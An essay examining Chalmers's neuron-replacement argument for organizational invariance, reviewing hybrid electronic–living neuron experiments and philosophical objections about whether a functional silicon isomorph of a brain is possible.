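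In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if no machine could copy a brain perfectly, even a million years from now, some principle must explain why, and a list of practical difficulties isn't enough. He thinks the search for such a principle leads more or less inevitably to what he calls freebits. These are tiny uncertainties to which nobody can assign even a probability. Chaotic processes in the brain would amplify them until they affected what it does. Freebits would have to begin in quantum states, since a machine could otherwise copy them without disturbing them. Our ignorance of them would also have to go back to the state of the early universe, or someone could learn about them by monitoring where they came from. Aaronson admits that this sounds like "a tall order".

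If freebits exist, nobody could make a copy of a person that reliably predicted what the person would do. Freebits would be less of an obstacle to replacing a neuron. An artificial part could be sensitive to freebits from outside just as the old cell was, and teleportation might transfer any already in the cell. But a designer couldn't check the part by comparing its probabilities with the neuron's, because behavior that depended on freebits would have no probabilities to compare.

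## What have artificial neurons in living circuits shown so far?

Researchers have been connecting artificial neurons to living ones since the early 1990s, often using the neurons that control the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. In the California spiny lobster, 14 neurons control the muscles that move shredded food toward the digestive tract. These neurons fire in a steady rhythm of bursts, which are quick runs of spikes separated by pauses. A cell called AB and two cells called PD, all joined by gap junctions, set the pace. Biologists can recognize each type of cell and know how the cells connect, so they can disable one and see what happens to the rest.

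### Repairing a lobster's rhythm

In the spring of 1999, physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) deliberately damaged a neuron in this circuit and replaced it with an electronic one made from $7.50 worth of parts (UCSD announcement, 1999). Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, report that the remaining neurons oscillated too irregularly for the muscles to follow until the electronic neuron restored the natural rhythm.

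The electronic neuron has only three variables, while a detailed description of the cell would need hundreds. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give equations for a later version. Without a fourth variable that they added, these are

d*x*/d*t* = *y* + 3*x*² − *x*³ − 0.99*z* + 3.024

d*y*/d*t* = 1.01 − 5.0128*x*² − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = 0.00215 × (3.966(*x* + 1.605) − *z*)

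Here *x* is the membrane voltage, *y* a fast current and *z* a slow one. During a burst *x* is high on average, so *z* slowly rises. Because the first equation subtracts *z*, the spikes eventually stop. Then *z* falls until a new burst can begin. The device is an analog circuit whose voltages follow these equations, with some error from the 5 percent tolerance of its components.

UCSD announced that the next step was to gradually replace each of the neurons with an electronic one, which would have carried out Chalmers's series in a lobster's stomach. None of the experiments described here went that far, and the 1999 result is also narrower than the announcement suggests. Pinto and colleagues describe it as replacing AB in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons, so the electronic neuron worked with only two living ones. In an intact circuit, AB also inhibits other neurons by releasing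 transmitter, which the electronic neuron couldn't do.

Pinto and colleagues then connected their four-variable neuron to a living PD cell that still had its natural gap junctions with AB and the other PD cell. One glass electrode measured the living cell's voltage. Another injected the current that a gap junction between the two neurons would have carried, and the electronic neuron received the same current with the opposite sign. The two neurons' bursts lined up, but their individual spikes didn't. Before the test, the researchers had cut the nerve that brings activating signals from other parts of the nervous system and used a drug to block chemical inputs from the rest of the circuit, which removed much of the chemistry that would make a replacement difficult.

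The rhythm is also fairly easy to restore. In the original experiment, reported in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, Szűcs, Varona and colleagues (2000) found that the rhythm came back whether the electronic neuron's own oscillations were regular or irregular. Living circuits of this kind can also produce similar rhythms from cells and synapses with quite different properties.

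This somewhat supports the possibility assumption, because Chalmers's grain only has to be fine enough to fix how a system is disposed to behave. But a lobster's stomach does only a few things, and an equally loose match in a person's visual cortex might change what he says about the color of a uniform.

### How a dynamic clamp works

A chemical synapse is harder to imitate than a gap junction, because its current also depends on how many of the receiving cell's channels are open. Researchers therefore use a dynamic clamp, a loop that runs thousands of times per second:

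1. An electrode measures the living cell's voltage, *V*.
2. A computer uses the artificial neuron's voltage to update *S*, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the synapse is open.
3. The computer calculates the current that a real synapse would pass, *I* = *G* × *S* × (*E* − *V*). *G* is the synapse's conductance when fully open, and *E* is the voltage at which its current stops.
4. An electrode injects that current into the living cell, which changes *V*, and the loop starts again.

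For signals in the other direction, the computer uses the living cell's voltage to calculate a current for the artificial neuron.

The constant updating matters because a synapse's current depends on the voltage of the cell it acts on. Suppose a living cell rests at −50 millivolts with a leak conductance of 100 nanosiemens. When an inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 200 nanosiemens and an *E* of −80 millivolts opens fully, its current starts at 200 nanosiemens × 30 millivolts, or 6 nanoamperes, and shrinks as the cell's voltage falls. The cell settles at −70 millivolts, where the synapse and the leak each pass 2 nanoamperes in opposite directions. A device that kept injecting 6 nanoamperes would push the cell to −110 millivolts, although the synapse it replaced could not push the cell below −80 millivolts.

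Existing equipment is fast enough for this. One pass through the loop took 100 microseconds in the hybrid circuits of *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*. In *Response of gonadotropin‐releasing hormone neurons from female mice to dynamic‐clamp‐simulated GABAergic conductances*, it took about 21 microseconds, so the computer could correct the current about 47 times per millisecond.

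Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues connected computer-model neurons to a living network in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992). Seven years later, UCSD called its own experiment the first in which artificial and biological neurons worked together in a network. According to Pinto and colleagues, the 1992 group's digital neuron had three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel. It replaced several different cells of the stomach circuit at various times, and many aspects of the rhythm stayed accurate.

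Other hybrids have used tissue from vertebrates. In *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system*, Yarom connected four electronic oscillators to a neuron of the inferior olive, a structure in the brain stem, though Pinto and colleagues note that the living cell sent nothing back. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, a jawless fish. When signals ran both ways, the combined system oscillated stably. In *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023) built a closed loop between an electronic neuron and slices of mouse hippocampus. All three experiments added electronics to living tissue rather than replacing a particular cell.

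### What the clamp leaves out

A dynamic clamp reproduces the current through a synapse but not the ions that would have carried it. For example, an electrode can inject as much charge as an NMDA receptor would have let in, but without the calcium that leads to lasting changes. The current also enters wherever the electrode is, usually in the cell body, while most synapses are on the dendrites.

Researchers can imitate a neuromodulator in the same limited way. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, a dynamic clamp gave crustacean neurons the electrical current that a modulator would have caused, but none of the modulator's other effects. Chamorro, Muñiz and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of the Dynamic Clamp Concept in Neurophysiology and Behavior*, extended the method to devices that inject tiny amounts of a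 drug in response to the tissue's activity. These devices deliver real molecules, but a neuron releases its transmitter at many separate synapses.

Hybrids that use electrodes inside the cells are also limited to one or a few living neurons, according to *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, although these electrodes give a very sensitive connection. An artificial neuron that contacted a thousand cortical cells this way would need at least a thousand electrodes, each inside a different cell.

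Living tissue may also adjust to an artificial part over time. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, used a dynamic clamp to add a model neuron to the lobster's circuit, which slowed the rhythm. Over several hours, the living part of the circuit raised its own frequency. A test lasting a few minutes can therefore miss slow adjustments in the living cells. The experiment added a neuron rather than replacing one, so a well-matched replacement might not provoke the same response. If it did, the adjustments in Chalmers's series could begin while someone was still installing the chips.

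### Matching one cell's voltage

Another kind of experiment compares an artificial neuron with a living one without connecting them. Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, did this for two kinds of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus and one from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing. They designed an analog circuit with an adjustable electronic counterpart for each ion channel. Then they injected a complicated current into the living cell, recorded its voltage for a little under a second, and had a computer search for the settings that best reproduced the recording. They tested the model with those settings by using it to predict the cell's response to further currents.

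In the main example, the model of a hippocampal cell predicted the next 1.96 seconds of the cell's activity. Across 60 current patterns, the voltages of the models and the living cells showed 94 to 97 percent agreement. Scores were much lower on the spike coincidence factor, which counts the spikes that occur at nearly the same time in both, after correcting for matches expected by chance. A score of 100 percent is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The hippocampal model scored 29 percent in one test and 43 percent in another, and the respiratory model scored 71 and 56 percent.

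The two measures differ so much because a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. An agreement of 94 percent means the typical (root-mean-square) error is 6 percent of the full height of the voltage swings. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes in a second, and treat each spike as a triangle that lasts one millisecond. A model that tracked the voltage perfectly between spikes but never fired would have an error of √(10 × 0.001 / 3), or 5.8 percent. It would also score about 94 percent, even though it would never send a signal to its neighbors.

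Abu-Hassan and colleagues' models fire spikes with realistic shapes. A fair judgment would compare their coincidence scores with how closely the living cell repeats its own spikes when it receives the same current twice. Mainen and Sejnowski's cortical cells repeated nearly all of their spikes to within a millisecond when the current fluctuated. If these rat cells are similarly reliable, a score of 29 percent is far below what normal variation between trials would produce.

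The comparison also tests the equations more directly than the chips, because the researchers ran the fitted models in software. In a separate experiment, they showed that a simpler set of the same equations accurately describes a real chip with three kinds of channel. When they tried to match a standard mathematical model of a neuron instead of a living cell, the coincidence scores were 91 and 97 percent. The lower scores with living cells must come from noise in those cells or from features that the fitted models lack.

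One such feature is active dendrites. Abu-Hassan and colleagues injected current into the cell body, which let them treat the neuron as a single compartment and leave out the calcium channels that are mostly in its dendrites. They acknowledge that a neuron in a living animal receives most of its signals through dendrites, which can produce their own spikes, and that the circuit would need a second compartment to model this.

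Dendrites make a neuron much harder to imitate. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained machine-learning networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron from the inputs to all its synapses. They needed a network with five to eight layers to predict spike timing to the millisecond. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, one hidden layer was enough.

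The size of such a network doesn't measure the neuron's complexity, though. In *The ELM Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same model neuron with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the earlier network. Their version keeps slowly fading internal memories, so it doesn't need a long record of past inputs to work out the cell's current state. Both studies support the idea that a compact device could compute when a neuron should fire. But the neuron they matched was a simulation without gases, modulators or growing synapses.

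### Devices that exchange chemicals with cells

Many artificial neurons produce signals on the wrong scale for living cells. A silicon neuron that Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built in 1991 fired in much the same pattern as a cortical neuron, but its spikes were about ten times as large. Newer devices come closer. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes an artificial neuron made from one memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. This artificial neuron leaks charge and fires at a threshold, as a neuron does, and it recovers within a millisecond of firing.

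In *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, Fu and colleagues (2025) made artificial neurons whose spikes have about the same voltage and energy as those of biological neurons. Surrounding chemicals could alter their firing, and one of the devices processed signals from living cells in real time. The electronics no longer have to amplify a cell's signals before using them, which removes a practical obstacle to connecting the devices to cells. In that demonstration, signals went only from the cells to the device, whereas a replacement neuron would also have to send signals to cells.

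A device can also detect a neurotransmitter and change as a result. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a "biohybrid synapse" by Keene and colleagues (2020), who placed dopamine-releasing cells on an organic electronic device. The dopamine reacted at the device's surface and changed its conductance, imitating plasticity, the way a synapse grows stronger or weaker with use. But the cells came from a rat tumor line, and the device acted as only the receiving side of a synapse.

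*An organic electronic biomimetic neuron enables auto-regulated neuromodulation* (Simon et al., 2015) describes a device whose input and output are both chemical. A sensor detects glutamate or acetylcholine, and when the concentration passes a threshold, an electrically controlled pump delivers acetylcholine somewhere else. The acetylcholine activated living cells through their own receptors. Of these devices, this one comes closest to Chalmers's transducers and effectors. But its sensor is far larger than a synapse and responds to the concentration in the surrounding fluid, and the device doesn't reproduce the behavior of any particular neuron.

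Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues (2023), in *Neural engineering with photons as synaptic transmitters*, replaced the signal between two neurons with light but kept the neurons themselves. Their *C. elegans* worms had a defect in glutamate signaling and didn't withdraw normally from a harmful touch. The researchers gave one neuron an enzyme that emits light when calcium rises, and gave its partner a light-activated channel. The worms' avoidance behavior then recovered.

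This experiment is good evidence that a connection can work with a different physical signal, as Chalmers assumes when he replaces the chemistry between neighboring chips with digital links. But it restored a simple behavior and didn't compare all the effects of the light with those of the missing glutamate. Living cells also still made the enzyme and the channel, both proteins.

### Memory prostheses

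The experiments closest to Chalmers's subject involve people. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They recorded spikes from two connected regions while each patient did a memory task, then used the recordings to build a mathematical model that predicts the second region's firing from the first region's. Later they stimulated the second region with the pattern the model predicted for successful memory, and the patients remembered about 35 percent better than without the stimulation.

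The patients kept all their neurons, and the prosthesis only added electrical pulses to their existing activity. It worked with the spike patterns of small groups of cells and released no transmitter. The improvement in memory also shows that this wasn't a replacement in Chalmers's sense, because a functional isomorph would remember exactly as well as the original person. Still, the result suggests that a model of the signals between two regions can capture something the brain uses, even though it leaves out nearly everything that happens inside the cells.

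### When is a device a duplicate?

Some of these devices have more in common with neurons than others. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* offers a way to decide whether a device duplicates a neuron or merely simulates one. The answer is always relative to a scientific model, which consists of equations and an interpretation that specifies what the variables measure and which physical processes change them. To simulate a neuron, a device only needs states that correspond to the values in the equations. To duplicate one, it must also have the properties that the variables measure, and those properties must change through the same kinds of process.

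The paper's example is a model of a forest fire on a grid, in which burning trees ignite their neighbors. A laptop running the model only simulates the fire, because nothing in the laptop burns. If students light and remove candles on a chessboard according to the model's rules, the fire is real, but the students are spreading it. If they instead use matches placed close enough to ignite one another, the fire spreads on its own, and the matches duplicate the forest fire relative to that model.

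The paper applies this to brains by deriving six conditions from a published model with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate would need parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses, spikes, moving ions, synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes, short-term and long-term plasticity, and the right connections. Existing devices seem to meet each condition separately, except possibly the right connections. For instance, Keene and colleagues' device responds to dopamine, and memristors can change with use. But no device comes close to meeting all six, and according to the paper, more conditions will probably turn up.

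By this test, the lobster's electronic neuron is a simulation relative to a biophysical model of the cell. It has a real voltage, but that voltage is changed by amplifiers and multipliers rather than by ions passing through channels. It still restored the rhythm, so an artificial part can take over some of a neuron's work without being a duplicate in this sense. Chalmers doesn't require his chips to be duplicates in this sense either.

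It isn't sufficient for replacement either. A device could duplicate a neuron relative to a model that leaves out nitric oxide, but neighboring neurons would still not receive the gas. The paper accepts that duplication is relative to a model in this way. It counts an artificial heart as a duplicate relative to models of blood flow, although the device is nothing like a heart in other respects. For neuron replacement, the model would have to include the neuron's entire local function.

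Chirimuuta, whom the paper quotes, thinks a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". The experiments somewhat support her view for chemical signals, because the devices that send them to living cells release the real substance. They support it less for electrical signals, because a few amplifiers can produce these well enough to drive a living cell.

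The paper also argues that a digital computer can't duplicate even the brain's computations. When the activity of a simulated neuron doubles, the computer stores a different pattern of ones and zeros, but no voltage in it doubles. The memory cells for two connected neurons are also no more closely connected than those for two unconnected ones. This point about connections applies to a simulation on a single computer, but not to Robot, which has a separate chip for each neuron and a real connection wherever the neurons had one. The point about voltage does apply to digital chips, but Chalmers can reply that functional organization requires the chips' states to depend on one another in the right way, and doesn't require any quantity inside a chip to grow in proportion to the neuron's activity.

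### How much of the local function has anyone matched?

The table compares the main experiments with what a replacement would have to do.

| Experiment | What the artificial part took over | Signals between living and artificial parts | Chemistry | Plasticity in the artificial part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobster circuit (Szűcs and colleagues; Pinto and colleagues) | one neuron's electrical rhythm | both directions | none | none |
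| Rat neurons (Abu-Hassan and colleagues) | nothing; it predicted a cell's voltage for about two seconds | none during the test | none | none |
| Dopamine synapse (Keene and colleagues) | the receiving side of a synapse | cells to device | detects dopamine | yes |
| Light synapse (Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues) | the signal between two worm neurons | one living cell to another | light in place of glutamate | not tested |
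| Memory prosthesis (Hampson and colleagues) | nothing; it added stimulation | both directions | none | none |

Researchers have matched voltage better than any other variable. Electronic neurons can produce realistic spikes and bursts, exchange current with living cells, and keep a simple rhythm going. The timing of single spikes is less accurate. In the tests above, the best coincidence score for a living mammalian cell was 71 percent. The devices built so far for chemical signals handle only one or two at a time, work at a much coarser scale than a synapse, and don't also reproduce a neuron's firing.

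No published experiment appears to have replaced a particular neuron with an artificial part that sends and receives the neuron's transmitters at its synapses. No one seems to have tried to reproduce a single neuron's nitric oxide, electric field and exchanges with glia in the same device, either. The electrical replacements involved only one or a few cells in a circuit of 14, so there is no evidence yet about how errors accumulate as more neurons are replaced. The only subjects in these experiments who could have reported a change in their experience were the patients with memory prostheses, who still had all their own neurons.

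## If no such part can exist, does the argument fail?

Suppose the laws of nature rule out any artificial part that could do everything a living neuron does. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, thinks this would be a problem for the replacement argument. Chalmers thinks it would not affect his argument. Both can be right because they have different conclusions in mind.

Schwitzgebel wants to know whether consciousness could exist in a body made of something quite different from ours, such as that of a silicon-based alien. He gives the replacement argument two premises. The first is that someone could make a functional equivalent of you out of a different material, and the second is that this equivalent would be conscious. Against the first he cites Cao, Block and Godfrey-Smith. A strict functional duplicate in silicon is probably impossible, he writes, because processes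 such as the diffusion of nitric oxide probably can't be replicated without the chemistry itself. (He also doubts the second premise. Even if experience faded, the chips would still give the person's introspection its normal inputs, so he thinks the person's failure to notice anything would prove little.)

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance corresponds only to the second premise. It applies to any silicon isomorph, but it doesn't imply that one is possible. If silicon can't do what neurons do, Chalmers writes, the assessment of silicon systems is "simply irrelevant" to the principle.

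*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts a similar conditional into mathematical form. Let *Q* be some feature of a system's consciousness, and suppose that *Q* depends only on the system's causal organization, *K*. Then for any system *P*,

*Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*))

where *F* is a fixed rule. If an artificial system *M* has the same organization as a brain *B*, it follows that *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*). The step is sound, but it applies only if *M* has that organization or someone can build it so that it does. Anyone who wants to conclude that a silicon system would be conscious therefore needs two things, the assumption that *Q* depends only on organization and a reason to think that *M* is possible. Chalmers argues for something like the first. The second depends on chemistry, space, energy and the rest of the physics.

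People often use the replacement argument to reach the stronger conclusion. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that surveyed experts gave a median probability of 90 percent that digital minds are possible in principle. One reason it lists is that conscious biological systems could gradually turn into artificial ones while keeping their functional organization. This assumes that such a change is possible, which Schwitzgebel doubts. Chalmers ends his paper by saying that his arguments support some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence, but they do so only if an artificial system can have the right organization.

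### If only living brains can have the organization

The principle is easiest to defend if no non-biological isomorph is possible. In logic, a statement of the form "every F is G" is vacuously true when there are no Fs. If there are no dragons, it is true that every dragon breathes fire, and also that no dragon does. Likewise, if silicon isomorphs are impossible, it is vacuously true that all of them are conscious, and also that none of them is. The principle then implies nothing false about silicon, but nothing informative either.

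Mogensen therefore treats the principle as one that could hold even if the only possible isomorphs of conscious brains were made of "neurons, glia, and the like". In his earlier working paper, he gives this as one of two ways in which the principle is weaker than we might have wanted a principle of substrate independence to be. He objects to the conditional and takes no stand on whether inorganic isomorphs are possible.

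If they aren't, a functionalist and someone who thinks that consciousness is essentially biological could agree about every possible copy of a human brain, because all the copies would be living and both would call them conscious. Cao makes a similar point about actual systems. A functionalist, a behaviorist and an identity theorist (who holds that mental states are brain states) might agree about which ones have minds, but for different reasons. She also denies that functionalism needs multiple realizability. In her view, if psychology's independence from biology depends on an empirical claim, a theory that assumes this independence without empirical evidence is flawed.

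*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being is not obviously possible. In air, such a being would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of most sand, whereas we breathe out a gas. Some defenders of biology may think carbon matters only because it is a better building material, since it forms stronger bonds and its oxides are gases. They can readily accept Chalmers's principle. Others may think carbon has an intrinsic nature that would matter even if a silicon duplicate worked perfectly. The paper suggests that this second idea fits better with panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic feature of matter. The second idea conflicts with the thinking behind Chalmers's principle, but if no silicon duplicate is possible, silicon will never provide a counterexample to the principle.

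If strange isomorphs are impossible, some well-known objections to functionalism also fail. Block imagined the population of China organized like a brain, and Searle imagined water pipes organized like one. Both expected readers to agree that such a system would have no experience. But if the laws of nature prevent people and pipes from having a brain's organization, these systems aren't counterexamples to a principle about what those laws allow. Cao gives the same reply to two other cases, Blockhead, a machine that picks its answers from a giant table, and Aunt Hillary, an ant colony that holds conversations. She says philosophers have misdescribed them, because nothing built that way could have the right functional organization. So a critic who denies that Robot is possible can't also use the population of China to refute Chalmers, unless there is some reason why people could reproduce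 a brain's organization when chips can't.

### If the mixed brains are the problem

A living brain is obviously possible, and Robot may be too, but perhaps no brain that is part silicon and part neuron can work. If so, the bridge premise is false, nobody could ever be in Joe's position, and the reductio doesn't apply to this pair.

Chalmers replies that gradual replacement is surely possible between some systems. He argues that it would be arbitrary to hold that invariance is true of those systems but no others. He adds that an objector who doesn't hold this must have some deeper objection, which Chalmers would like to hear.

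We can call two possible isomorphs of a person connected if a series of small, organization-preserving steps leads from one to the other. If the fading argument works, it shows that a conscious system can't be connected to an unconscious one. If all the isomorphs are connected, the principle follows for all of them. If they fall into separate groups with no connection between them, the argument applies only within each group. Chalmers may be able to connect neurons to silicon indirectly, for example through a third material that works with both. But if brains are in one group and Robot is in another, the fading argument gives no reason to think that the two groups are alike in consciousness.

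Chalmers uses a similar point himself against the objection that his argument proves too much, since a parallel argument would show that anything that behaves like a person is conscious, even a giant lookup table. He gives two answers in his 1996 book. The first is that systems on the way to the lookup table wouldn't share his judgments about their experience. The second is that there is no obvious way to get from him to the table in small steps that preserve behavior, so the parallel argument probably can't be made. I think the second answer is right. But if the lack of such steps defeats the argument about lookup tables, then having no such steps between brains and Robot would defeat Chalmers's argument too.

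The remaining objection, that of arbitrariness, rests on the idea that laws of nature are simple. It would be fair against someone who proposed, as a law, that invariance holds only where gradual replacement is possible, but a defender of biology doesn't have to propose that. Liquids that mix freely with water tend to dissolve some salt, while oils, which separate from water, dissolve almost none. The link might seem arbitrary to someone who knew nothing about molecules. The uneven electric charge on many molecules helps explain both properties; the ability to mix with water doesn't itself make a liquid dissolve salt. In the same way, some deep difference between chips and neurons might explain both why they can't work together and why only one of them supports experience.

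Mogensen describes one such theory, on which consciousness is a particular kind of functional organization *of neural tissue*, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. On this theory, an experience is a pattern of activity that spans the brain, and when the active matter is entirely silicon, the pattern is no longer brain activity. The theory applies equally to all living brains and excludes Robot, without referring to replacement. The defender of biology can therefore avoid the arbitrariness Chalmers has in mind.

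Such a theory would still need evidence. Chemists had good reasons to identify water with H₂O, since its composition helps explain why water boils when it does and why an electric current splits it into hydrogen and oxygen. A defender of biology would have to find something about experience that neural tissue explains and organization doesn't. This is hard because any feature of the tissue that affects what neurons do to one another belongs in a sufficiently fine-grained description of their organization, and Robot has a counterpart to it. Nothing a person says or does could reveal a feature that has no such effect.

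Chalmers has a separate argument against adding an ingredient such as biology to organization. Everything he knows about his own experience fits the hypothesis that it depends on organization plus biology, but it fits equally well with organization plus being Australian, or plus being within a hundred million miles of a star. He thinks all these additions complicate the law without explaining anything, like an exception to Newton's third law for objects made of gold. I think the comparison is unfair to biology, which affects nearly everything about how a brain works, while nationality does not. But it does show that the defender still has to explain why consciousness would depend on biology as well as organization. In a book manuscript, *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel likewise says it would be challenging to show that consciousness depends on something like a certain type of biological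 neuron, or on storing information in long carbon molecules. He adds that nobody has yet explored such arguments adequately, and he expects cleverer ones to appear.

So this case doesn't settle the dispute for either side. Chalmers can still argue for a law that covers both islands, but its support now comes from simplicity rather than from the thought experiment about Joe.

### If only approximate copies are possible

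No two people have the same neurons connected in the same way, so no one is an exact isomorph of anyone else. Taken strictly, then, the principle doesn't even imply that your neighbor is conscious. Chalmers says that the principle alone is compatible with the "solipsistic thesis" that his organization, and only his, gives rise to experience.

To deal with this, he briefly sketches a weaker principle, that a system organized *similarly* to a conscious system has conscious experience too. The argument resembles the one about chips, but the organization gradually changes instead of the material. Suppose Chalmers's brain were changed bit by bit until it was organized like his neighbor's. If he stayed rational throughout and kept most of his beliefs about his experience, it would again be strange for the experience to vanish.

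The same weaker principle could cover an imperfect Robot. It is needed only for errors that exceed a neuron's own noise or change its probabilities. But it requires several premises that the original argument doesn't need.

First, a gradual change from the person to the imperfect Robot must be possible, and every system along the way must work. This is the bridge premise again, but it is somewhat easier to satisfy because the parts used along the way may be imperfect too.

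The path also has to keep the person rational and leave the beliefs intact. This is true by definition for exact isomorphs, since their processes work as well as the original's, but for approximate ones it is a prediction about the effects of the errors, and it could be false. If Joe's color discrimination and his experience of color both got slightly worse with each chip, that would be no more bizarre than falling asleep.

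A third premise is that the total change stays small, which small steps alone do not guarantee. If each of 100 steps preserves 99 percent of whatever matters and the losses compound, the last system keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of what the first had.

Finally, the systems have to be similar in the respects that matter for experience, and counting neurons is a poor way to measure that. A small injury to both sides of the upper brain stem can put a person in a coma while leaving more than 99 percent of the brain's neurons undamaged. To apply the weaker principle to a silicon system, we would need to know that its errors aren't like this injury, so we would need some idea of which parts of the organization matter for experience. The exact principle is attractive largely because we can apply it without knowing that.

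An imperfect Robot might still include most of the processes that matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* observes that critics of the "Neuron Doctrine", the idea that only spikes matter to the mind, may only be limiting which algorithms could produce digital consciousness, rather than objecting to digital consciousness itself. On Chalmers's view, for example, simulated nitric oxide would work as well as the real gas if it had the right effects inside the system.

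Even if all these premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the original argument's. They would show that a system with similar organization has *some* experience, perhaps rather like ours, but not that red looks exactly the same to it as it does to a person.

### If only living parts can replace living parts

Everyone's neurons replace their own molecules, and Chalmers brings this up in his argument about the switch. He says that if experience depended on details of the material, our experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing. He thinks we rule this out because we assume that we would notice a significant change, and an opponent who accepts unnoticed changes in the silicon case has given up that assumption.

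This turnover provides real instances of the principle, because you have replaced many of your atoms since last month but kept nearly the same organization. But the new proteins are of the same kinds as the old ones, so someone who thinks experience requires those kinds of protein also predicts that experience will survive the turnover. Turnover is therefore good evidence only that experience doesn't depend on which individual atoms are in your head.

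A slightly bigger change would be to use different isotopes. A carbon-13 atom is about 8 percent heavier than an ordinary carbon atom and forms the same bonds, though some reactions are slightly slower. Suppose a person's food contained so much carbon-13 that it gradually replaced most of the ordinary carbon in her brain, and her neurons went on working as before. According to the principle, her experience would stay the same. Almost everyone would agree, including people who think that Robot would feel nothing.

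Surgeons have also put new neurons into human brains. Since the late 1980s, some people with Parkinson's disease have received grafts of dopamine-producing cells from human fetuses, and in a few the cells survived for more than a decade. A few patients received cells from fetal pigs. These operations weren't replacements in Chalmers's sense, because surgeons usually placed the cells where the brain needed dopamine, not where the lost neurons had been, and nobody tried to reproduce the old connections. In mice, embryonic neurons grafted into damaged visual cortex have come closer to replacement, forming connections and responding to visual patterns much as the lost cells would have.

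Suppose that such grafts could one day match the old cells exactly and that no artificial part ever could. The principle would still imply that a person's experience doesn't depend on where a neuron came from, whose genes it carries, or perhaps even which species it belongs to, as long as it does the same job. A series of grafts could replace all of someone's neurons, and the fading argument would apply at every step. But the brain would be made of neurons throughout, so someone who thinks only neurons can support experience could accept that experience survives the whole series.

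Chalmers thinks there is "no principled reason" why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience if changes within neural tissue don't. His opponent would need to supply such a reason if silicon could do the same job as neurons. But if it can't, the replacement also changes the brain's organization, and Chalmers has no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

### Searle's paralyzed patient

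Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that we could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in silicon, though he stresses that he could not establish this by reasoning alone. He uses the replacement story only to distinguish conceivable outcomes, and he tells it with three endings. In one, the patient's mind and behavior both survive. In another, which Chalmers answers at length, the behavior continues while the mind gradually disappears.

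In the remaining version, the patient's mental life doesn't change, but he gradually loses the ability to act on it until he is completely paralyzed. The chips keep his heart and lungs going, and he hears the doctors say that he is brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system. He wants to shout that he is still conscious. Searle adds that the chips aren't really necessary to the story, because cutting a person's motor nerves would have the same result, and some patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are fully conscious but unable to move.

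Chalmers responds to the suggestion in a footnote, saying that a system left paralyzed or otherwise impaired doesn't have the organization of the original, so the principle doesn't apply to it. This is correct, because the principle gives a sufficient condition for having a certain experience, not a necessary one. A person can clearly go on seeing red after losing the ability to say so.

If an attempt to replace neurons ended in paralysis, that would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to turn a person into Robot this way. A milder failure would matter too. If chips left the patient with slurred speech and a poor sense of color, and he complained that everything looked dull, his experience might well have faded, and that would not be absurd.

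Chalmers's answer also affects what a real experiment could show. He says that someone could in principle install a silicon circuit in his head and flip the switch, and that we already know he would report no change in his experience. He grants that this would not be a proof but thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously. Yet any isomorph would give that report, whether or not its experience had changed, because making the same reports is part of being an isomorph. If he did report a change, he would have to conclude that the circuit wasn't isomorphic. So the experiment would be a good test of whether artificial parts can match neurons, but a much weaker test of the principle, since no possible report could count against the principle.

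### What would an impossible isomorph experience?

A defender of the argument might reply that even if no chip can replace a neuron, we can still ask what Robot would experience if one could. Chalmers says something like this about merely technological obstacles. He writes that what matters is what such systems would experience if they existed, whether or not anyone can build them. This is a good reply when the obstacle is technological, but it is less clear that it works when the laws of nature forbid the system.

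Questions about what the laws forbid do sometimes have answers. A body has an inertial mass, which resists being pushed, and a gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. As far as anyone can measure, the two are always equal. What would happen if a body had an inertial mass of 1 kilogram and a gravitational mass of 2? In Newton's theory its acceleration is

*a* = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × *g*

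so it would fall at 19.6 meters per second squared, twice as fast as everything else. In Einstein's theory, falling bodies follow the curvature of space and time, and there is no separate gravitational mass to double. The question has no answer until someone says what is supposed to replace the theory. The two theories agree that all ordinary bodies fall alike, but they disagree about whether the question about this impossible body even makes sense.

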